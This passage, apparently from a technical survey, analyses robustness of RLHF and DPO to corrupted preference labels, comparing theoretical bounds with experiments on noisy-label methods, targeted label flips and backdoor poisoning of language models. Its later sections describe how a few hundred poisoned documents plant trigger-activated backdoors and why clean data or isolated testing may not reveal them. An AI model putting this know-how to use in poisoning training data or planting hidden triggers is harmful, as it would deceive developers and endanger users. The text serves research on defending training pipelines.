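With d = 10, tolerating a 1% share of malicious feedback raises the bound on total loss from 10,000 to 110,000. With d = 100, tolerating the same share raises the bound above about a million, which is uninformative because the total loss can't exceed that.

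Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a developer with d = 10 thinks an attacker may control 1% of the labels. Without protection, the loss is about 10,000 if the raters are honest and may reach a million if they are not. With protection (C̄ = 10,000), it is at most 110,000 in both cases. On these figures, protection gives the lower expected loss if the probability of an attack is above about 10%, or above about 53% if d = 50. These losses are worst-case limits, so the real break-even probability could be quite different, but it does rise with the dimension.

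As the number of labels T grows, the free tolerance of √T covers more labels but a smaller share of them, 0.1% of a million and 0.01% of 100 million. The $500,000 contract that Lambert describes buys at most 500,000 comparisons at a dollar each, which makes √T about 700. If 200 raters split the work equally, one malicious rater supplies 2,500 labels, more than three times the free tolerance. With d = 10, setting C̄ to 2,500 would raise the bound from about 7,000 to about 32,000.

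### When the penalty shrinks

The lower bound relies on an attacker who uses its budget only when the good option appears, which a weak adversary can't do. In the example with ten outputs, suppose a weak adversary picks 1,000 of the million rounds in advance, and the learner shows output 2 in 1,000 rounds chosen at random. The two sets share only about one round on average.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses this weakness in a general method called COBE, which turns an algorithm that needs the corruption level as an input into one that doesn't. He et al. show that COBE combined with their own algorithm has regret Õ(d√T + dC′), where C′ is the budget as counted for a weak adversary. Their algorithm has the same guarantee when it is given C′, so not knowing the budget increases regret by at most logarithmic factors.

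The size of the corruption term depends on the starting algorithm. With one algorithm in Wei, Dann and Zimmert's paper, the term uses a larger measure of corruption, the square root of the product of T and the sum of the squared changes. For 1,000 changes of size 1 in a million rounds, this measure is about 31,600. Di and colleagues point out that COBE doesn't work against a strong adversary, and the lower bound of He and colleagues rules out any substitute that is also near-optimal on honest data.

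Di and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues with an algorithm for preference labels between K separate options that needs no estimate of C and whose regret grows only linearly with C. In that setting, the attacker sees the outcomes of all pairwise comparisons and corrupts some of them before the learner picks a pair. The attacker knows more than a rater about the honest results but doesn't know which result the learner will see.

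Most of these gains require the learner to choose at random. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) proves that any deterministic algorithm can suffer regret of order d√T + dC′. The paper's own algorithm reduces the corruption term to √d·C′ if it knows C′. With d = 100 and a budget C′ of 10,000, that cuts the term from a million to 100,000. In each stage, the algorithm draws actions at random from a fixed distribution, then drops those that look clearly worse than the best. Earlier methods of this type fixed only how many times to try each action, so an attacker could predict the order if the program followed a set schedule. When the learner doesn't know the budget, random choices can make the difference between a defence that adds almost no regret and one that fails completely.

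#### Pricing and search

Not knowing the amount of corruption adds similarly little regret in pricing. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who sees a customer's features, posts a price and learns only whether the customer bought. The customer buys if the price is at most their valuation, which is a weighted sum of d features. An attacker can falsify the seller's feedback in up to C rounds. A seller who knows C can limit regret to order Cd + d² log T over T rounds. A seller who doesn't know C can limit it, with high probability, to order Cd + d² log T + d log² T. For a million rounds and d = 1, the extra term is about 190 before constants.

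The two algorithms show where knowing C matters. In a simplified version of the problem, the seller also learns whether the price was close to the customer's valuation. A seller who knows C in this version keeps 2C + 1 separate sets of past observations, each of which gives a range for the valuation. False signals can corrupt at most C sets, so at least C + 1 are accurate. The seller sets the price at the (C + 1)-th largest of the ranges' lower ends, which is never above the true valuation and only slightly below it.

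Without C, the seller can't decide how many sets to keep. Castiglioni and Stradi's algorithm instead keeps one set and checks it at random. The seller usually posts a price at or slightly below the estimate, and occasionally one slightly above it. If a customer buys at the higher price or refuses the lower one, that contradicts the estimate, so the seller discards the set and starts again. Checks at the higher price lose a sale whenever the estimate is right, so the algorithm makes them less often as it gathers evidence about similar customers.

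Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that the extra log² T is unavoidable. Even when d = 1, no algorithm that isn't given C can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term smaller than log² T. Their proof resembles that of He and colleagues. A seller who does well against honest buyers with a valuation of 1/2 posts a price above 1/2 in only a few rounds. If the valuation is really 1, an attacker can hide this by reporting no sale in those rounds.

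The pricing problem is easier than learning from raters in two ways. First, when C is unknown, the attacker must choose which rounds to corrupt before the seller draws a price, although it can choose the false signal afterwards. Second, the features determine the valuation exactly, so one honest sale proves that the valuation is at least the price. An honest preference label proves much less, because even honest raters often prefer the worse output.

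The penalty for not knowing C, the number of corrupted signals, isn't always large, even against a strong adversary. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) studies a learner that guesses an unknown quantity, such as the right dose of a drug for a patient, and learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. The attacker sees each guess before deciding whether to flip the signal, and the learner doesn't know C. If the loss is the distance between the guess and the truth, and the quantity depends on a single feature, Zuo's algorithm limits the total loss over T rounds to order C log T. With 1,000 flips in a million rounds, C log T is about 14,000.

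The bound is much worse if the learner is a seller who loses the whole sale by guessing too high. With one feature, it is then of order √T + C√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is about a million for the same 1,000 flips. Zuo's algorithm for the distance loss checks both ends of its estimated range whenever it narrows its search, and starts again if a check fails. A check at the edge of a narrow range adds little loss when the loss is a distance, but a seller loses a full sale on any check above the valuation, however narrow the range is. The hard problem in He and colleagues' paper is closer to the seller's, since each trial of an option that looks bad adds the same fixed loss.

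### Fixed datasets with thin coverage

A learner with a fixed dataset can't run checks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that without full coverage, an algorithm that isn't given ε can't do well on both honest and corrupted data. If the algorithm does well on honest data whenever the dataset covers the benchmark policy, even when the dataset covers other behaviour thinly, its suboptimality gap on corrupted data can be at least 1/2. The proof needs only two options and numerical rewards.

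The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons. Output A appears in all of them, mostly against a weak reference answer that it beats easily. Output B appears in only 1,000 of them, all against A, and wins 75%. If every label is honest, B is better than A by 1.1 in log-odds, and 1,000 labels leave almost no doubt that B is better. But an attacker who controls 0.5% of the data could have flipped 500 of these labels. Honest raters may then have preferred A 75% of the time, which would make B worse by 1.1.

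A developer who assumes all the feedback is honest should choose B. One who assumes 0.5% of it is malicious has no reliable evidence for B, and a corruption-robust method would keep A, because its guarantee compares the result only with outputs that the data cover well. Both developers have the same records, but the right choice depends on the malicious share ε, so no rule that uses only the records can serve both, even with unlimited data in these proportions.

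Good coverage removes the problem for a single pair of outputs. If all 100,000 comparisons were between A and B, 500 flips would move the recorded share by only half a percentage point. The developer could choose the output with more wins without knowing ε, and would lose at most about 0.02 if that choice were wrong. Some methods still need ε when coverage is good. For example, the trimming method of Mandal and colleagues uses it to decide how many comparisons to leave out.

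Zhang, Chen and colleagues contrast their result with online learning, where an earlier algorithm handles any unknown ε if it has an exploration policy that keeps collecting varied data. Its error is of order √ε for a given quality of coverage. Without such a policy, the best method they cite handles only corrupted shares up to order 1/√T, the same order that He and colleagues' result tolerates without a worse guarantee. Online learners have an advantage because they can test their current policy by collecting new data with it.

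The result for the exploration policy doesn't contradict He and colleagues' lower bound, because the two use different measures of failure. Exploration keeps trying options that look bad, and regret counts the loss from each trial. If only the quality of the final policy matters, these losses don't count, and the only expense is collecting the data.

### What this means for setting up RLHF

Which of these results fits RLHF depends partly on who sees the outputs. When a developer pays raters to compare outputs that no user will see, a bad output costs only the rater's fee. The developer can then tolerate more corrupted labels by paying for extra labels on outputs that look unpromising. Suppose an attacker can flip 500 labels, and the developer wants no output's recorded win rate to move by more than five percentage points. Each output must appear in at least 10,000 comparisons. With ten outputs,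 this takes 50,000 comparisons, or $50,000 at a dollar each. Withstanding 5,000 flips takes 500,000 comparisons. This approach works only if the number of labels the attacker can flip stays fixed as the dataset grows.

The regret results apply more closely when the feedback comes from users. A chat service that shows users two answers and asks which they prefer gives some of them a worse answer each time it tests an unpromising output. If it limits these tests to protect users, it collects fewer honest labels on unpromising outputs, so malicious raters can attack those outputs more easily.

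In either case, the developer can't set the tolerance from the labels alone and needs outside evidence about the malicious share, for example from trusted data. Without it, a reasonable starting point is the damage one bad rater or data source could do. For the 200 raters in the earlier example, that would mean a threshold of at least 2,500 labels.

The theory can't be used to calculate a number for a large model, though. Even with honest raters, the bound d√T is informative only when the number of comparisons, T, is greater than d². If d is 4,096, the width of the last layer in LLaMA 7B, T must exceed about 17 million. To tolerate a corrupted share ε, dε must also be below 1, so ε can't exceed about 0.024%. These figures use the full width as d, but far fewer directions may matter for preferences. The theory also assumes fixed features, which doesn't hold when the developer trains the whole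 network. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid world, and they call measuring the effect of corruption in practical RLHF interesting but challenging.

Standard RLHF training also has no setting that corresponds exactly to C̄. The closest choices are how many suspicious labels to discard and how large to make τ, the penalty for moving away from the old model. Both protections reduce performance on honest data, because discarding the least likely labels also removes honest minority opinions, and a larger τ weakens the effect of all feedback. In the earlier example of the neutral and flattering answers, raising τ from 0.05 to 0.5 would change the neutral answer's share from 88% to 55% with honest labels and from 12% to 45% with corrupted ones. The attack would do much less damage, but the developer would also lose most of the benefit of honest labels.

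## The case that worst-case models are too pessimistic

Researchers who build robust training methods usually make milder assumptions than those behind the lower bounds. They expect most false labels to be ordinary mistakes and language-model feedback to have more structure than the hard problems in the proofs. If these assumptions hold, the error floor and the regret bounds overstate the harm from false labels.

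### Ordinary mistakes and informed attackers

A paid rater knows less than the strong adversary in the online proofs, because the rater can't see what the model has learned or how other raters voted. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trace unreliable labels to disagreement between annotators, AI judges' biases, and surface cues such as length or confident wording. Sometimes the two outputs being compared are about equally good, so any label is partly arbitrary.

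Purely random mistakes don't create an error floor. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, an honest preference p appears in the records as

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, an output that raters prefer 60% of the time gets 56% of the labels, and one they prefer 90% of the time gets 74%. The better output still gets most of the labels as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. The developer can compensate by collecting about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate.

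Shared biases are harder to fix. If many raters favour long answers, their mistakes lean the same way, and more labels from them only confirm the bias. Di and colleagues also defend the assumption of an informed attacker, arguing that in many real applications attackers know which options the learner has selected before they flip a label. Lacking this knowledge matters mainly for the regret bounds, since random contamination leaves a floor of order ε even without it.

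### Clear majorities

When honest raters agree strongly, a small share of corrupted labels can't reverse the ranking. If 90% of honest raters prefer one output, an attacker who flips 5% of all the labels on that pair reduces that output's share to 85%. The attacker would have to flip 40% to produce an even split. The error floor therefore mainly affects close calls, where choosing the wrong output loses little. At a 5% share, the attacker can hide a lead of at most 0.20, so if one choice in five is that close, the average loss is at most 0.04.

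This argument assumes that the attacker spreads the false labels evenly. An attacker who puts them all into one topic can make 40% of that topic's labels false while corrupting only a small share of the whole dataset.

It also assumes that the developer can see the majority, but many datasets have only one label per pair. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate that if flipped and honest labels are equally likely, and the developer knows the true reward difference d between the outputs, the best possible test for whether a label was flipped is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 27% when |d| is 1 and 5% when |d| is 3. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires reward differences of order log n. For 100,000 comparisons that is about 11.5, a difference at which only about one honest label in 100,000 would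 favour the worse output.

### Shared features and typical problems

The hard instances in the proofs contain one good output among many unrelated ones, so labels on the other outputs give no information about it. Language-model outputs share many properties. If accuracy makes an answer good, labels on thousands of other answers also show that raters value accuracy.

In the earlier example with ten unrelated outputs, an attacker with 1% of the labels could hide a 55–45 preference for the best one. If the same preference came from a property in which the two outputs differed in every comparison, the attacker would need 5% of the labels to hide it.

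However, shared features also spread the effect of false labels. If an attacker rewards flattery on a few topics, the model may become more flattering on topics the attacker never touched. The model must still learn a property that appears in few comparisons, such as the correct dose of a rare medicine, mostly from those comparisons.

The bounds are also minimax results, so they describe the hardest problem, and typical problems may be easier. Di and colleagues list results that depend on the gaps Δ between the best option and the others. For K separate options and preference labels, an algorithm by Saha and Gaillard has regret of order C + Σ 1/Δ + √K, up to logarithmic factors. With ten options and gaps of 0.1, the last two terms add up to about 93 for any number of rounds, while the worst-case term √(KT) is about 3,200 for a million rounds.

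Large gaps between options reduce the loss from ordinary learning but not the corruption term C. This algorithm also faces an attacker who must act before the learner picks a pair. A strong adversary may have corrupted a problem that looks easy by hiding the best option.

### R3M and sparse errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, turned the milder assumptions into a training method called R3M. It adds a separate error term δ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label:

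P(recorded label) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

If δ is zero, the label follows the usual formula. A positive δ can account for a label that contradicts the scores, so the scores don't have to change as much to fit it. R3M assumes that the errors are sparse, meaning that δ is zero for most labels. It fits the reward model and the error terms together by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ) + λ|δ|

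The second part is an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for each error term in proportion to its size and so sets most of them to exactly zero. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the reward model fixed and set each δ to log(1/λ − 1) − m, or to zero if that is negative. Here m is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score.
2. Keep the error terms fixed and update the reward model.

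The first step is a single formula, so it adds almost nothing to the training time. With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, and δ is positive only if the reward model scores the rejected output higher. If it scores the rejected output three points higher, the label in ordinary training pulls on the score difference with 95% of the maximum force. R3M sets δ to 3, which reduces the pull to 50%. In general, it caps each label's pull at λ, so an outlier has less influence but still pulls the scores in the wrong direction.

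#### The recovery guarantee

Bukharin and colleagues prove their guarantee for a model that stores a separate score for each of M combinations of prompt and output. The average squared error in the score differences, plus the average squared error in the δ terms, is at most

(4/γ²) · (4s + C₀M)/n

where n is the number of labels, s is the number with a nonzero error term, and C₀ is a constant. γ shrinks exponentially as the allowed rewards and error terms grow. If s is no larger than M, the error shrinks at the same rate as with honest labels.

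If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the part of the bound that depends on s stays constant however much data the developer collects. Luo and colleagues point out that R3M's theory therefore needs the corrupted share to shrink towards zero, as it would if the number of false labels grew like √n. If 1% of the labels are corrupted and the limits on rewards and error terms are both 1, the bound is at least 28. The squared error in the score differences can't exceed 8 in that case, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also excludes a rater who always picks the worse output, since that would require an infinite error term.

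The theorem sets the penalty to the equivalent of λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value, raising δ by one unit adds one unit of penalty but reduces the rest of the loss by less than one, so every δ is zero and R3M becomes ordinary training. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about R3M's ability to find outliers. It does support the case against pessimism, because it shows that a few errors of limited size do little harm to ordinary training.

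#### Experiments with R3M

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on simulated robots, using labels generated from a known reward. When mistakes fell mostly on close calls, R3M clearly helped. At the middle noise level, it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.85 on the Ant task and from 0.41 to 0.65 on Hopper. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward.

They also flipped the pairs with the largest true reward differences, where there should be the least trouble if the argument from clear majorities is right. The table shows the scores for ordinary training and R3M.

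| Share of labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

Both methods largely failed at 25%. No difference between them is larger than the standard deviation across the ten runs of ordinary training.

The language-model experiments applied R3M to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, and trained Llama-2 7B on existing human labels for dialogue and summarisation. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before preference training. Compared with DPO alone, R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summarisation. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. Filtering out doubtful pairs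 did slightly better on summarisation (62.6%) but took twice as much training.

R3M gave a nonzero error term to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, which suggests that many were mistakes. But the method flags any label that contradicts the model strongly enough, so some may be honest minority opinions. R3M still did better than DPO when some labels were also flipped at random.

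### Tests on noisy labels since 2025

Later methods differ in whether they correct all labels alike or judge each one. A method called robust DPO (rDPO) corrects them all for an assumed flip rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − ε) · loss(label) − ε · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

If flips are random and ε is correct, this loss equals the honest loss on average, because the flipped labels' contributions cancel. The guide suggests that ε between 5% and 20% covers most real annotation noise, but gives no source for that range.

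Other methods estimate how reliable each label is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability, ignores the pair if that probability is 50%, and can train on the reversed label if the probability is higher. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, compares each label with the model's current preferences during training. It treats the label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, and accordingly reinforces it, reverses it or discourages a strong preference either way. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using the datasets' existing labels, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The gains were uneven, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters won only 42.5% of comparisons on one benchmark.

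Luo and colleagues propose RW-DPO, which gives each label a weight between 1 (fully trusted) and 0 (reversed). They randomly flipped some of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the result, and measured win rates against a model trained by DPO on the unflipped data. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | rDPO, given the true rate | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
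|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Both newer methods held steady even when 30% of the labels were false, although neither found most of the false labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO detected only about 30% of the flips and also flagged 11–13% of the honest labels. Since both methods beat DPO even without added flips, much of the gain probably comes from training less hard on doubtful pairs in general.

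Some tests show less robustness. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports results with up to 30% of the labels randomly flipped in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset. Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels rose, including the paper's own, which did best by limiting updates that conflict with the model's current preferences.

### When an attacker chooses the flips

These methods rely on false labels being rare or random, but a deliberate attacker can control a fixed share of the data and place false labels where they help the attack most. All the false labels added in language-model tests of R3M, RW-DPO and CompassDPO were random flips.

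*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compares random and chosen flips. It uses 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit, and flips 30% of the labels. The flips are either random, placed on the pairs with the most influence on training, or arranged to steer the model towards a target. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and one that DPO trained on honest labels. Lower is better.

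| Method | No flips | Random flips | Most influential pairs | Steering towards a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the steering attack. Its correction makes every label pull harder. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, a label on two outputs that the model rates equally pulls 2.5 times as hard as in DPO. Random false labels point in many directions, so their stronger pulls cancel out, but the attacker's false labels work together and the correction amplifies them. Dr. DPO reduces the weight of labels that the model finds hard to fit. Once the model has begun to fit the false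 labels, the honest ones that contradict them become the hard ones.

The trimming method of Yang and colleagues removes the pairs whose flips could change training most, without trying to work out which labels are false. It worked well when the attacker flipped exactly those pairs, but did worse than DPO against the steering attack, where it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped against that attack. WDPO, designed for changes in the data between training and use, was hardly affected by any attack. But when there were no flips, both WDPO and the method with the penalty ended up well away from the honest result.

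In this experiment, the attacker sees the whole dataset, which a single rater doesn't. Luo and colleagues simulated a simpler pattern, in which label flips depended on a property unrelated to the true preference. Raters could follow such a rule without seeing anyone else's labels. Across flip rates of 10–40%, the angle between the learned and true preference directions averaged 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 when the labels were correct. None of the robust methods brought the learned direction much closer to the true one.

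Luo and colleagues prove that their method can recover the right direction when a fixed share of labels is flipped, even if the flips depend on the content of the pairs. But the proof requires the typical lead to grow faster than log n, which makes honest raters nearly unanimous and leaves almost no close calls. It also requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction already, and they note that a minority of flips tied to a property of the outputs can prevent that.

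Yang and colleagues describe flipping 30% of the labels as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. Their policy is a simple model on fixed text features, not a full language model. On three datasets, their methods with a penalty ended up closer than DPO to the result from honest labels when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. When the attacker flips fewer labels, the defence could distort the result more than the attack does.

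## The case that worst-case models are too optimistic

Regret and the suboptimality gap average the loss over all prompts, but an attacker may want control of only a few. A model that gives dangerous advice about one medicine, or misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears, can earn almost the same average reward as an honestly trained one. A developer can therefore meet the theoretical guarantees and still release a model that fails where the attacker wants.

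### Concentrating false labels on a slice

The calculation here is a derivation from the definitions of the corrupted share ε and the local share η, not a published theorem. Suppose a slice makes up a fraction s of all comparisons, and an attacker who can change a share ε of the dataset puts every change into that slice. The local share is then

η = ε / s

If honest raters in the slice prefer one output with probability p, the attacker can lower that output's recorded share to p − η by flipping a fraction η of the slice's labels. The labels split evenly when η = p − 1/2, and any further flips reverse the preference. At η = 1/2, even a unanimous preference becomes a tie. With ε = 0.5%, the attacker can force a tie in any slice of up to 1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 500 flips can make 1,000 comparisons uninformative about what honest raters prefer.

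The table shows the largest slice that the same attacker can bring to a tie. The last column is the average loss over all prompts if the model then picks the worse output on every prompt in the slice.

| Honest preference in the slice | Local share needed | Largest slice at ε = 0.5% | Reward lead | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 25% | 2% | 1.10 | 0.022 |
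| 90% | 40% | 1.25% | 2.20 | 0.027 |
| 99% | 49% | 1.02% | 4.60 | 0.047 |

The lead that the attacker overturns grows more than tenfold from the first row to the last, while the average loss only about doubles. An attacker who flipped 0.5% of the labels evenly across the whole dataset could hide a lead of 0.02, causing about the same average loss as in the first two rows. A slight loss everywhere and a severe loss on 1% of prompts can therefore have the same average. Blanc's exact results for classification also allow the harm to be concentrated. The best guarantee for a learner with fixed answers is an error of 2ε, here 1%, and all of that error can fall on one topic.

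These figures assume strong contamination. Under random contamination, an attacker who also writes prompts can turn a unanimous preference into a tie only in slices that make up at most about 0.5% of the data. An attacker who can't choose the prompts controls a share of about ε in every slice.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) carried out such attacks on ordinary classifiers in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, making the models misclassify a chosen part of the population across several datasets and model types. The errors fall on natural inputs, so the attack needs no trigger. A group's size isn't the only thing that affects how vulnerable it is. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested strong attacks on many groups in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, and found large differences in how easily the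 attacks succeeded.

### Aiming at a single input

In the extreme case, which learning theorists call instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the one input on which the model should fail. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) contrasts this with untargeted poisoning. If an attacker corrupts b of m examples without a particular target, some learner can keep its error to order b/m, so corrupting one example in 1,000 causes an error rate of roughly 0.1%. Against a targeted attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, a learner designed only for honest data can fail on nearly every input the attacker picks.

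The share of examples a targeted attacker needs to change may shrink as the training set grows. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) considers an input that the learner would get wrong for a small fraction of possible training sets. An attacker can make the learner get it wrong every time by changing √(m · ln(1/e)) examples on average, where m is the number of examples and e is the original failure rate. For a million examples and a failure rate of 0.1%, that is about 2,600 examples, or 0.26%. For 100 million examples and the same failure rate, the share is about 0.026%.

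Learners designed for such attacks do better. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that when honest labels are always correct, the best achievable error is of order dε. Error here means the share of inputs on which an attacker targeting that input could force a mistake, and d is the VC dimension (not the feature dimension), the largest number of inputs that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. Honest raters disagree, so the case with noisy labels is closer to RLHF. For that case, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best excess error is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. A learner can reach it only by making some choices at random, since an attacker who corrupts even a small share of the data can force any deterministic learner to an error near 1. With ε = 0.5% and d = 10, and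 leaving out constants, the formulas give 5% and 22%, compared with about 0.5% for an untargeted attacker.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a separate limit for each input. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, then with N training examples no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. Suppose a rare medicine appears in one comparison out of 1,000, and one honest comparison is enough to learn the right answer. Then n is about 1,000, and in a dataset of 100,000 the limit is about 100 poisoned comparisons, which is also the number of honest comparisons about the medicine. The conjecture therefore agrees with the slice calculation up to a constant factor, but it has not been proved in general.

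These limits don't imply an equally large effect on average performance. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that each input may require its own set of poisoned examples, so one set may not affect many inputs. A developer can therefore be fairly safe from an attacker who wants to make the model worse overall but badly exposed to one who wants a single wrong answer.

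### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Experiments on language models show how small the poisoned share of the training data can be. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random, meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when a trigger phrase appears. They trained three models per setting, and some settings gave the 600M and 2B models half or double the usual amount of text.

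An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In all the models, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

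A second set of experiments continued pretraining Pythia, an openly published 6.9-billion-parameter model, on data poisoned to implant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. The share of poisoned examples varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor had similar success rates in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the stage where RLHF takes place. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a language-switching experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The required number also depends on the learning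 rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest. These experiments poisoned example answers, which the model learns to imitate, but other researchers have planted backdoors through preference labels.

#### How far clean training weakened the backdoors

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though not always by much. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining for at least 1,700 clean steps, the attack's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. It fell at different speeds in runs that had started with equally strong backdoors. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, the success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

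Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training with examples in which the model answers German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia up to 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to oppose. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

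### Why a tiny error floor is consistent with a working backdoor

For the 13B model, the corrupted share ε is 0.00016%. If that share of preference labels on a single pair of outputs were corrupted, an attacker could hide a reward lead of only about 0.000006. Multiplying ε by the feature dimension d, as in the hard problems with many separate outputs, gives 0.7% for d = 4,096. Both figures imply almost no average harm, which is consistent with the experiments, where the models wrote normal text when the trigger was absent.

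The backdoor works because honest data never contain the trigger. Among prompts that do, s is close to zero and the local share η is close to 100%. Doubling the amount of clean text halves ε but leaves η unchanged, so adding clean data doesn't offset the poisoned examples. The coverage conditions fail for the same reason. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for preference labels requires coverage of at least 5ε in every direction, and honest data have zero coverage in the direction that represents the trigger.

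This explains why the share matters so little, but not why the attack needs about 250 documents instead of 10 or 10,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The number also varies between settings. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 would have been 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The backdoor also stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A general safety limit of 250 would have been too cautious in that setting and not cautious enough for GPT-3.5-turbo.

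Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German to users with a certain name. On their own, these examples had no effect. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind with other names cut the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%, but the model then answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this behavior.

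The proposed explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't separate them. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't call for German, so the model attributes the behaviour to the name. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect. The result depends on the model, since Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone can therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is mixed with clean data.

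### Backdoors that survive the whole training pipeline

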